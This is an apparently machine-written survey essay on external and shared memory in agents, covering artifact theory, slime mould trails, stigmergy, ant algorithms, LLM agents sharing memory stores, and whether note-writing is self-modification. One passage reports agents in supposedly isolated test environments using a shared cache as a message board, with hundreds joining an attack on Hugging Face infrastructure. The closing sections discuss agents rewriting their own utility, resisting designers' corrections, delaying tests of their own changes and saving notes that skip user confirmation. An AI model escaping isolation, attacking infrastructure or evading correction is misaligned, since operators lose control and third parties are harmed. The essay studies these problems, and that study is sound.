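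A survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), lists memory actions as an open problem because their effects can appear long after the period that current methods consider. It suggests adapting eligibility traces, which Loch and Singh used to pass credit back to earlier actions. *MemQ* (2026) uses a similar method but measures distance by how memories depend on each other instead of by time. If an agent used note A to write note B, and B later helps it solve a task, B gets credit and A gets a smaller share, no matter how many tasks ago the agent wrote A. The method improved results on eight benchmarks. Its convergence proof assumes that the links between notes stay fixed, but a working agent keeps adding new ones.

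## Can surroundings serve as memory without any memory-setting action?

The cart has to take an action to change its bit, and a language model has to write its notes. But someone walking through snow leaves footprints without trying to, and can follow them back later. The snow records the walk, although nobody designed it as storage and the walker took no extra action.

### What a folded page guarantees

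In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, John Martin, Fraser Mince and colleagues call an observation o an artifact of a different observation o′ if an agent that sees o must have seen o′ earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she picks up the book again. The folded page is an artifact of the unfolded page because she never sees the page folded without having seen it unfolded before.

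Their main theorem is that an artifact allows a shorter record of the past. If a history H has m observations and contains an artifact, there is a record H′ with m − 1 observations such that

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

Here Oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The shorter record therefore predicts the next observation just as well. Martin and colleagues prove this by deleting the observation that the artifact guarantees. This loses no information because the artifact is still in the record and implies the deleted observation. If several artifacts guarantee different observations, the agent can drop one observation for each artifact.

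The proof deletes what the agent saw exactly k steps ago, so the artifact has to guarantee what happened at that step. The definition requires the artifact to guarantee only that it happened at some point. Suppose a lamp flashes on either the first or the second step, a door opens on the third, and a bell rings on the fourth only if the flash came on the first. The open door guarantees that the lamp has flashed. But if the agent deletes the flash, the histories "flash, dark, door" and "dark, flash, door" both become "dark, door", and the agent can no longer predict the bell. It could leave a gap where the flash was, but it would then have to store the gap's position. In a talk in May 2026, Martin revised the definition by adding a condition on the steps between the observation and the artifact, but the observation can still come any number of steps before the artifact.

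### Fewer weights for the same reward

Martin and colleagues test whether an agent uses its surroundings as memory by measuring how much internal capacity this saves. They count capacity as the number of adjustable weights in the agent's value estimates. An agent passes if it earns at least as much reward with an artifact in view as a larger agent of the same design earns without one.

The agents had to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start. Each cell had its own faint 8-by-8 pattern of black and white pixels, and the agent saw the nine cells around its position. The goal and the walls were invisible. In some versions of the grid, a path or a set of shapes was also visible.

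Some agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates an action's value as a weighted sum of the pixels. Those with fewer weights saw only the centre of the image. The others used DQN with a small neural network and saw the whole image. The table shows the linear agents' total reward, which equals the number of times they reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs.

| Visible in the grid | 16 weights per action | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
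|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks (circles, squares and so on) | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
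| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path in view, an agent with 16 weights per action reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights per action and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. The path helped the neural networks less. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer averaged 4,313 with the shortest path and 3,658 without it.

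Other marks had weaker effects. For linear agents, the random path and the misleading path each passed the test at the 5% significance level in two comparisons, and the landmarks passed in one. For DQN, the random path passed in one comparison, the landmarks in two and the misleading path in none. A path that leads the wrong way can still help an agent recognise where it is, so the agent can learn where to leave it.

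### A memory or a hint?

The designers drew the fixed paths before the agent started moving. The agent learns nothing about where it has been from seeing one, so the path seems more like a hint than a memory.

Martin and colleagues take three requirements for external memory from *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind* (Sims and Kiverstein, 2021): a memory should help with decisions, it should be possible to change it, and some process should select what is relevant. A fixed path fails the second requirement because the agent can only read it. Martin and colleagues reply that the path still reduces the capacity the agent needs, which suggests to them that reading matters more than writing in navigation and that the requirements may need refining. They add that another agent could have left such a path.

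This reply shows that a path can be useful without being writable, but so would a hint be. The landmarks were also useful without being writable, and they do not record anyone's journey.

Martin's talk justifies the test by assuming that achieving a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment. If the agent needs less, the environment must have supplied the rest. It is doubtful that the amount is fixed, because a visible path makes the task easier. A linear agent needs 169 weights per action to represent every cell's image independently when there is no path, but it can do well with a path by recognising a few horizontal and vertical lines. The agent may therefore need fewer weights even if the environment has supplied no capacity.

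The smallest agents also had trouble seeing. With 16 weights, an agent sees only 4 by 4 pixels, a quarter of one cell. If each pixel has a 10% chance of being black, that view is completely blank in nearly one cell in five. A thick line gives such an agent something to see, even if the agent doesn't need memory.

An agent with the full view doesn't need to remember anything in this task. Every cell looks different, so the current image is enough to determine the best move, whereas the cart in the middle of its track needs to know whether it has been to Load. By the paper's definition, both grids in the experiment contain artifacts, including the one without a path. Every run to the goal starts in the same cell, so any other view is an artifact because it guarantees that the agent has already seen the starting view.

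### A trail the agent makes by moving

The setup in the last row of the table is closer to leaving footprints in snow. As the agent moved from one cell to the next, the environment drew a faint line between the two cells and erased other pixels at random. With the settings used, a mark lasted about 144 steps on average. The agent had no separate action for writing and no reward for leaving or following a trail. As it learned, its trail settled on the route it used most.

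This trail does depend on the agent's past, but the evidence that it saved capacity is weak. The trail passed the test only at 256 weights, where the agent with a trail averaged 7,599, compared with 6,434 for an agent with 400 weights and no trail. But that larger agent also did worse than an agent with 256 weights and no trail, which averaged 6,842. The trail's advantage over this agent of equal size is about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance. Martin and colleagues also report weaker evidence at 400 weights, but the only larger agent without a trail did slightly better on average, with 7,784 compared with 7,639.

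A fading trail also can't provide the certainty that the definition requires, because a few random pixels may look like the remains of a line. Martin and colleagues agree that external memory need not be certain in general. They defend the strict condition as a simple assumption that is enough to prove their theorem, and leave artifacts that give only partial information to later work. The theorem therefore doesn't yet cover the most natural of their examples.

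Even a perfectly clear trail would show where the agent went but not in which direction, and it would mark dead ends as clearly as routes to the goal.

### Slime as a record of where not to go

A living organism, the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, provides better evidence that a trail can work as memory. It is a single cell with many nuclei and no brain, and it leaves translucent slime wherever it crawls. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) first gave 40 slime moulds a choice between two arms of a Y-shaped maze, one clean and one with slime on it, with the same food at the end of each. All but one chose the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the moulds crossed it and showed no preference.

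Reid and colleagues then placed a U-shaped barrier between each mould and a well of sugar solution. The sugar spread through the jelly underneath, drawing the mould into the U. To get out, the mould had to move away from the sugar. Half of the moulds started on clean jelly, and the other half started on jelly already coated all over with slime, so that their own trails no longer stood out.

| | Clean surface | Surface coated with slime |
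|---|---|---|
| Moulds tested | 24 | 24 |
| Reached the sugar within 120 hours | 96% | 33% |

The moulds on coated surfaces spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already explored as the moulds on uncoated surfaces did. Both groups moved at about the same speed, so the coating did not just slow the moulds down. When Reid and colleagues removed the barrier, moulds on both surfaces reached the sugar equally well, with one failure on each, which suggests that the coating did not hide the sugar from them.

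This control is more informative than the grid without a path. The mould still left a trail on the slime-coated surface, but the slime no longer distinguished explored ground from new ground. A similar test for the grid would cover every cell with trail marks, so that the marks were still visible but gave no information about the agent's route.

The mould needs no memory-setting action, since it leaves slime by moving. Its response to the slime is more flexible than a fixed reflex. Sims's *Memories without brains* describes a 2013 follow-up experiment which found that a mould would cross slime to reach highly nutritious food. Sims argues that slime becomes a memory only when a mould encounters it and uses it to decide where to go. On this view, the memory belongs to the mould that uses it, even if a close relative left the trail.

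The organism has an internal memory as well as its trail. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime-mould cognition, describes evidence that the tubes inside the mould thicken near food and so record where the food was.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in the notebook and goes to 53rd Street too.

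Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto, because his notebook entry explains his actions as Inga's memory explains hers. They also imagine a twin whose body is identical to Otto's but who has mistakenly written "51st Street" in his notebook. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the difference between their beliefs must lie in the notebooks. The argument relies on a parity principle, which holds that a process we would call cognitive if it happened in the head is also cognitive when it happens outside.

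Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's case that distinguish his notebook from other useful objects: he almost always consults it when it is relevant, he can easily access its contents, he automatically trusts it, and he wrote each entry because he had accepted it as true. They consider the fourth debatable.

A path in the grid is a weaker case of external memory than Otto's notebook. The agent never accepted the designers' path, and its own trail records its movements, not its conclusions. The agent can also read either one only when it is nearby, while Otto carries his notebook with him.

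Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, objects that human memory doesn't work like a notebook. The brain stores things that a person never believed, alters them in storage and during recall, makes many of them inaccessible, and checks what it retrieves before accepting it. The function of human memory is to construct useful representations, while a notebook's is to preserve what someone wrote. The paper concludes that the two are different kinds of thing and that external memory isn't memory at all, yet Martin and colleagues cite it as a source for their requirements.

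The reply is that the case for an extended mind doesn't need the notebook to be a memory. Michaelian accepts that Otto's notebook does something we would call cognitive if it happened in his head, and that this is enough for an extended mind if the parity principle is true. Rowlands argues that critics misread the principle when they take it to require external processes to resemble internal ones.

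Michaelian's objection also depends on how human memory works, so it doesn't apply to every machine. In the corridor, a dial inside the agent preserves its setting in the same way as a dial outside it, and both dials have the same function.

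## How do groups use a shared environment as memory?

Footprints in the snow can guide both the person who made them and anyone who comes along later. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed that termites coordinate their building in a similar way. A termite that finds a certain arrangement of soil adds to it, and the new arrangement prompts the next addition, by the same termite or another. Grassé called this stigmergy, from the Greek words for "sting" and "work".

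In *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, Theraulaz and Bonabeau explain how termites build pillars. At first the workers drop pellets of soil at random. The pellets contain a pheromone, a scent that attracts other termites, so a spot that happens to collect several pellets soon collects more. Once a heap reaches a critical size, it grows into a pillar. If there are too few builders, the scent fades between visits and no pillar forms.

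The same mechanism can guide a builder that works alone. One species of solitary wasp builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages. In 1978 Smith made a hole in the neck of a half-built funnel, and the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first. It evidently chose its next step by responding to the structure in front of it, treating a hole as the cue to start a funnel. Theraulaz and Bonabeau point out that if a wasp can't tell its own work from another's, two wasps can in principle build the same nest without any further ability.

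### How an accident becomes a trail

Ants lay pheromone as they walk and tend to follow it. Deneubourg, Aron and colleagues (1990) gave Argentine ants a bridge to food with two branches of equal length. The ants used both branches at first, but most of the traffic soon settled on one. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, give a formula that closely matches the results. If U ants have taken the upper branch and L the lower one, the next ant takes the upper branch with probability

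(U + k)^h / [ (U + k)^h + (L + k)^h ]

A larger k means it takes more traffic before the marks have much effect, and a larger h means ants favour the stronger trail more heavily. The best fit has k at about 20 and h at about 2.

Suppose that seven of the first ten ants happen to take the upper branch, and that later ants divide exactly as the formula predicts.

| Ants so far | Upper branch | Lower branch | Chance that the next ant goes up |
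|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 58% |
| 100 | 65 | 35 | 70% |
| 500 | 406 | 94 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 887 | 113 | 98% |

With h = 1, the chance would stay at 54% on average, and the early accident would never grow into a fixed choice.

In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) filmed individual ants and found that an ant's turning angle was proportional to the difference between the pheromone on its left and right, divided by the total. They showed mathematically that this proportional response, combined with random variation in direction, can still produce the disproportionate choice of the stronger trail at a fork. Individual ants can also be unreliable at following trails. In *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence*, only 336 of 570 black garden ants at a fork with one marked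 arm took that arm.

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) gave ants a choice between two branches of different lengths. When one branch was twice as long as the other, the colony chose the shorter one in most of 14 experiments, although no ant needed to compare them. The first ants to return had taken the short branch both ways, so that branch was the first to get two layers of pheromone.

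### Evaporation as forgetting

In another 18 experiments, the ants had only the long branch for the first 30 minutes. When the short branch became available, the colony kept using the long one. The formula predicts that after 500 ants have crossed by the long branch and none by the short one, only one ant in 677 would try the short one.

The formula ignores evaporation, which hardly matters in an experiment that lasts an hour. If the trail lost 5% of its strength with every crossing, and each ant added one unit, the trail on the long branch would level off at 20 units however many ants used it, and one ant in five would try the new branch. But a colony that forgets this fast can't choose between two equal branches. When evaporation exceeds 2.5% per crossing, the formula predicts that traffic stays evenly divided. Termites have the same problem when there are too few builders to keep the scent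 fresh.

According to *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000), Argentine ants' pheromone lasts too long for them to switch to a shortcut that appears late. Black garden ants can use their private memory of direction to correct the colony's shared memory, the trail. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues reported in 1997 that an ant in the middle of the long branch often notices that it is heading almost at right angles to its goal and turns back. Argentine ants can also give up a trail when the food goes bad. They did so when the field experiments in *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* replaced the sugar solution at the end of an established trail with a toxic version that tasted good.

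### Trails and piles that engineers copied

Engineers use simulated ants on problems such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. In ant colony optimisation, each simulated ant builds a complete tour. It chooses its next city with a probability proportional to

τ^α / d^β

where τ is the amount of pheromone on the link to that city, d is the distance, and α and β set how much each one matters. After all the ants have finished, each link's pheromone changes to

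(1 − ρ) · τ + Σ Q/L

where ρ is the evaporation rate, the sum runs over the ants that used the link, L is the length of each ant's tour and Q is a constant. Ants that found shorter tours therefore leave stronger marks. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz give 0.5 as a typical value of ρ, far faster than real pheromone evaporates.

Evaporation helps ants switch to a shortcut that opens late. Suppose ten ants per round choose between routes of lengths 1 and 2 by pheromone alone, with α and Q both 1. Both routes start with one unit of pheromone, but only the long one is open for the first 20 rounds. With ρ = 0.5, the long route levels off at 10 units, so the short one attracts 9% of the ants when it opens. If the ants always divide as the formula predicts, the short route's share rises to 32% after four rounds, 59% after seven and 80% after ten. Without evaporation, the long route would have 101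 units when the short one opened. The short route would attract 1% of the ants at first and take about 3,000 rounds to reach half.

This basic version does badly on large problems. Better ones also try small changes to each tour, such as swapping two cities.

*From Local Actions to Global Tasks* (Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg, 1994) describes robots that used stigmergy without any pheromone. The researchers scattered 81 small pucks over a square arena and released the robots, which pushed pucks in front of them. When a robot felt the resistance of three or more pucks, it backed away from them and set off in a random direction. The robots couldn't communicate, didn't know where they were and had no instructions about where to build, but they eventually gathered all the pucks into one pile.

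Large piles grow at the expense of small ones because of their geometry. A robot can take a puck from a pile only by grazing the pile's edge, while a more direct hit usually makes the robot drop what it is carrying. Large piles are easier to hit directly and slightly harder to graze. A pile's size records earlier deliveries and influences later ones. Beckers and colleagues describe the environment as "a sort of external memory, accessible to all".

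One robot could finish the job alone, and three were fastest. With four or five, the robots lost too much time avoiding each other, and they sometimes broke up piles as they turned away. In a separate 20-minute test, adding a fourth robot led to just over 100 extra encounters, which used up more than 13 of the 20 minutes of work that robot added.

### When the writers and readers are learning

The robots and simulated ants follow fixed rules. If agents learn while they share a memory, each one's environment changes as the others learn. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition of external memory, a fixed writing distribution Γ gives the probability of each memory state after a write. When other agents write to the same memory, Γ also depends on their policies, so it changes as they learn. The proof that Q-learning converges with hidden state doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the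 environment itself stays the same.

The signpost example shows the difficulty when two agents split the task. One sees the sign and writes the bit, and the other reads the bit and turns. They still succeed with probability ½ + ½ · w · r, but w now depends on the writer and r on the reader. If w is 0.8 and r is 0.5, they succeed 70% of the time. If the reader then changes r to −0.5, they succeed only 30% of the time, even though the writer has not changed. The writer may then reverse its code just as the reader changes back, which leaves them still mismatched.

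Credit is also hard to divide between the agents. With w = r = 1, the pair gains 50 percentage points over chance, and removing either the writing or the reading would eliminate the whole gain. If each agent received credit for what the pair would lose without it, the two credits would add up to twice the gain. If only the agent that turns received a reward, the other would have no reason to write. If ten later agents used the same note, its writer should get credit for helping all ten, possibly long after its own task had ended.

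An agent may also write informative notes that nobody uses, which corresponds to a high w and an r of zero. Lowe and colleagues found in 2019 that this can happen when learning agents exchange messages. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) adopts Lowe and colleagues' distinction between "positive signalling", where a message carries information about its sender, and "positive listening", where it changes what the receiver does.

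Language-model agents can work out a code together without any change to their weights. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had a sender and a receiver invent one, guided only by their past attempts. Agents that each kept a private notebook coordinated most reliably, scoring 0.867 at a channel capacity of 25. Agents without notebooks did best at moderate capacity and got worse as the vocabulary outgrew what they could track in their context. The private notebooks kept the shared code stable because the agents didn't have to work it out again each round.

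### Language models that find each other's notes

Abrahamsson and colleagues tested whether agents would use a shared memory without knowing it was shared. Each of four agents received a short arithmetic task and access to a store where it could save values under names. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents.

Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to multiply the sum of the digits of 861298 by a second number, which only another agent could calculate. Both agents checked the store and found it empty, so they saved their own results, 34 and 39, under the names used in their tasks. When they checked again, each read the other's entry and submitted the right answer, 1,326.

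A second researcher rebuilt the software independently. The table shows how often both agents gave the right answer in each version, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Condition | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with a reminder to check the workspace again before submitting | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| The same, but each agent has its own store | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Shared store, without the reminder | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
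| Shared store that already contains both results, with the reminder | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Without the reminder, the agents still looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, but none listed its contents again after its partner had written something. They also saved results less often, with at least one of the two agents saving a result in only 28 runs in one version and 23 in the other, compared with all 50 with the reminder.

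Pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 agents failed because they rarely saved their results. Even with the reminder, at least one agent saved a result in only 10 of 50 runs in one set and 9 of 50 in the other, and the pair succeeded in none of the first set and one of the second. When the store already contained both results, the pairs succeeded in 48 and 50 runs. These models could read a useful entry but differed in whether they wrote one. Across the main experiments, an agent saw someone else's entry in a listing in 501 runs, and in 493 of those an agent read such an entry.

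Agents have also found shared stores outside experiments. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from each other turned a shared cache of software packages into a message board. The evaluation group METR, cited by Abrahamsson and colleagues, counted about 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs how agents improvised a similar meeting place on somebody else's wiki.

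### Marks compared with messages

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as places where language-model agents can coordinate without messages. Beckers and colleagues describe the advantages of this approach for robots. When robots use messages, the sender has to describe what needs doing and where, and the receiver has to be within range, be free to listen, and remember the message until it can act. A mark left in the environment stays where the work is, so a robot only needs to pass by to detect it.

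The drawback is that a mark has no effect until another agent looks at it. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' runs without the reminder, 29 of 100 GPT-6 Astra agents in one version and 24 in the other had a partner that saved its result. Of these, 16 and 9 had already submitted an answer by then, so a message would have come too late as well. The other 13 and 15 never looked again, but they were still working, so a message delivered straight into their context would have reached them.

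Agents that can message each other don't necessarily discuss much, though. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), agents used messages mainly to announce what they were doing, ask for help and assign actions.

A message board combines features of both, because its messages stay available but agents have to check for them. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), agents using Claude Fable usually checked the board, found it empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. If every agent does this, the summaries come too late to help. Agents using Google's Argon model put more effort into organising joint work. In one condition, directives made up 18% of what they posted, compared with 9% and 8% for OpenAI's Astra and Sol. This may explain why the Argon agents gained more from communicating,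 although they did worse than Astra and Sol without it.

### Entries that are wrong or out of date

Agents that share a store can overwrite each other's work by accident. In the run with the digit sums, the other two agents had unrelated tasks, but both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". One wrote 52 and the other replaced it with 77. When the agent that had written 52 read the entry back, it rejected 77 as wrong for its task and submitted 52.

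Such accidents can also look like cooperation. In a version of the experiment with different wording, agents using GPT-5 nano read entries by other agents 76 times. In 61 of those reads, the agent was looking up a name it had used itself, but another agent had since overwritten the value. The two agents with the joint problem did not both get it right in any of 50 runs.

An entry that was correct when one agent wrote it can also be out of date by the time another reads it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a customer's shipping address while another keeps retrieving the old one.

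Wrong entries do the most damage when nothing else contradicts them. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted errors into a single agent's memory and traced their effect on its answers. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted values were still in memory, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the distorted record. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. Agents with separate memories can provide such evidence for each other, but agents that rely on one store may all read the same mistake. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites 2024 research finding that harmful content spreads more readily through shared memory than through separate ones.

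Mistakes can spread between agents before anyone notices them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the original error and its first visible symptom. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and an agent then acted on it. In one set of runs, misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with five for invented facts.

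One possible remedy is decay, modeled on the way ants' pheromone trails evaporate. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) uses a form of it in a system where agents improve a shared piece of work. Decay can clear out old entries that nobody uses, but it may also remove a correct entry that agents rarely need, and a false one can survive if agents keep repeating it. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend keeping agents' stores separate, giving each agent its own set of names, and logging what agents write. The entries in their experiment didn't include the author's name, so a GPT-5 nano agent that looked up its own note had no direct way to tell that another agent had replaced it.

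## Is writing to persistent memory a form of self-modification?

Self-modification means acting in a way that changes how one will choose later. An agent that saves a note for later sessions seems to do this, since the note changes how it will act in them without any retraining. But a shopping list also changes how a shopper will choose later, and few people would say that a shopper who writes one has modified themselves.

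### Two notes, two policies

Write θ for a language model's weights, o for what it observes and m for the notes in its memory. The probability that it takes action a is

π_θ(a | o, m)

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for an agent whose actions include adding, updating and deleting notes. With θ fixed, the formula gives one map from observations to actions for each value of m, so changing m changes the map.

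Suppose a user tells an agent to empty a scratch folder and not to bother asking for confirmation. The agent could save either of two notes:

- Note A: "When emptying the scratch folder, don't ask for confirmation."
- Note B: "Don't ask for confirmation."

If the agent follows its notes literally, it will respond to later requests as follows.

| Later request | No note | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
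| Empty the scratch folder | Asks first | Acts | Acts |
| Change the account that receives payments | Asks first | Asks first | Acts |

Each column is a policy, and by writing a note the agent picks a column.

The cart does the same when it clears its bit. If the bit belongs to the environment, though, the cart follows the same memoryless policy throughout and only its observation changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) takes a similar view of learning. It defines a policy as a rule that maps the whole history to an action. Q-learning is part of such a rule, so a program that learns this way never modifies its policy. By that standard, an agent that always writes and reads notes in the same way does not modify itself either.

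Others count memory as part of the agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats an agent's memory as part of its continuing identity, along with its beliefs, commitments and goals. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, list both memory and weights as components of the agent's state. If an agent is a physical part of its environment, there may be no definite answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such agents as made of parts that can be modified like anything else. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, doubt that anyone can define self-modification for these agents, since no clear line separates them from their environment.

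### How a note differs from a change of weights

Changing the weights is the clearest case of self-modification, and text in a model's context can have exactly the same effect on its output. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove this for a simplified transformer block, which consists of an attention layer followed by a small network. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for token x on its own, A(C, x) its output when the context C is present, and W the first weight matrix of the small network. The block gives the same output without the context if W changes by

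ΔW = W · [A(C, x) − A(x)] · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Suppose the weight W and the attention outputs are single numbers, W is 2, and the context raises the attention output for some token from 1 to 1.5. Then ΔW is 1, because the changed weight times the original output (3 × 1) equals the original weight times the new output (2 × 1.5). If the context raises another token's output from 2 to 2.2, ΔW is only 0.2. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic blocks.

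Writing a note still differs from changing the weights. In the example, the equivalent weight change is different for every token, and the computer never calculates or stores it. Deleting the note leaves the model exactly as it was before, whereas a fact learned in training is spread over billions of weights and can't be removed by deleting a line. People can also read a note, but not a change of weights.

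A note also affects behavior only through the weights. Two models can read the same note and act differently, and a note in a language the model never learned would not usefully change its behavior. Rewriting the weights could in principle give the model any policy its network can represent, while notes can only select among the policies that the present weights allow.

### Undoing changes that do not pay

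In the 1990s, researchers built programs that could change their own policies and take the changes back. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, treated a policy change as an action like any other, which takes time and which the policy itself can select. Before each change, the program saves the part of the policy that it is about to alter. At certain checkpoints it tests whether its changes have sped up its reward. Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, t′ the time of the latest surviving change and t″ the time of the one before. The program keeps the latest change only if

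[R(t) − R(t′)] / (t − t′) > [R(t) − R(t″)] / (t − t″)

Otherwise it restores the saved version and tests the previous change in the same way. The earliest change has to beat the average over the program's whole life.

Suppose a program changed its policy at step 40, when its total reward was 4, and again at step 70, when the total was 13. By step 100 the total is 25. The program has earned 0.25 per step over its life, 0.35 since the first change and 0.40 since the second, so it keeps both changes. If the total at step 100 were 19 instead, the three rates would be 0.19, 0.25 and 0.20, and the program would undo the second change but keep the first.

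Each change gets credit for everything that came after it, including rewards from later changes that it made possible. Jiang and colleagues' memory controller lacked this kind of credit because its update rule ignored benefits in later tasks.

In one experiment, a program searched for routes to a growing set of goals in a maze, and after each success it made the instructions it had used more likely. When it carried its experience over from one set of goals to the next, the whole series took 873,000 steps with the success-story algorithm and 1,820,000 without it. The algorithm kept about 6% of the changes. After the fifth goal, for example, the policy was too strongly biased toward the shortest solution for that goal, and undoing some of the changes made the sixth easier to find.

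In another experiment, one instruction could raise the probability of any other, so the program could also change how it changed itself. After training on simpler functions, it learned to compute (x + y − z)⁸ in about 100 million trials, where random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. The program could also influence when the next checkpoint came, and so delay the test of its own changes.

Schmidhuber and colleagues do not promise that the algorithm finds the best policy or improves at any particular speed. The algorithm judges each change from a single stretch of experience, so if an agent applied it to notes, a good note could fail the test because the next tasks happened to be harder. Note B would pass for as long as skipping confirmation saved time and nothing went wrong.

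### Which agents have a reason to change themselves?

The success-story algorithm evaluates changes after they are made, whereas Everitt and colleagues asked which changes an agent would choose to make. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the agent's next policy or its next utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board.

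Whether the program types the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose it wins half its games but would win only a tenth if it stopped playing to win, a win is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table gives its expected total from the next game onward.

| Kind of agent | Scores the future by | Predicts the choices of | Types the command | Leaves itself alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
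| Hedonistic | Its future utility | Its present or future policy | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility | Its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present utility | Its future policy | 1 | 5 |

Only the hedonistic agent has a reason to change its goal. The ignorant agent does not foresee that the change will affect how it plays, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent has a reason not to change its goal.

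Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts chooses equally good actions by the original utility, in every situation the agent actually reaches. Adopting a policy that would choose badly after some possible observation would lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every observation some probability, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved an earlier version for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain.

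A drawback of this result is that a realistic agent also resists its designers if they try to correct a badly specified goal, and it may modify itself so that it no longer explores.

### Do the assumptions hold for notes?

Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification can describe an agent that keeps notes. In their model, policies have names, and the agent changes its policy by choosing a name, which an interpreter turns into behaviour. A note can serve as the name and the language model's weights as the interpreter. The assumptions behind their theorem are harder for such an agent to meet.

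One assumption is that the agent's modifications do not affect what it observes or how it scores outcomes. An agent observes its own notes when it reads them back, so this assumption can hold only if the notes count as part of the agent. Even then, a user may read the file and react to it, and the agent may observe that reaction.

The model also leaves out changes that others make to the agent, even though other people and programs can edit its notes. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem for agents whose code is fixed but whose memory the environment can rewrite. Such an agent can detect a forgery if its record contains an action it would never have taken. But the environment can let the agent record several steps, erase half of them and alter the last remaining observation. All the recorded actions still look right, so the agent can't detect the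 change even with unlimited computing power. An agent has less to check in a note, which may not record any actions.

Perfect optimisation is a further assumption. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, its loss can be as large as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

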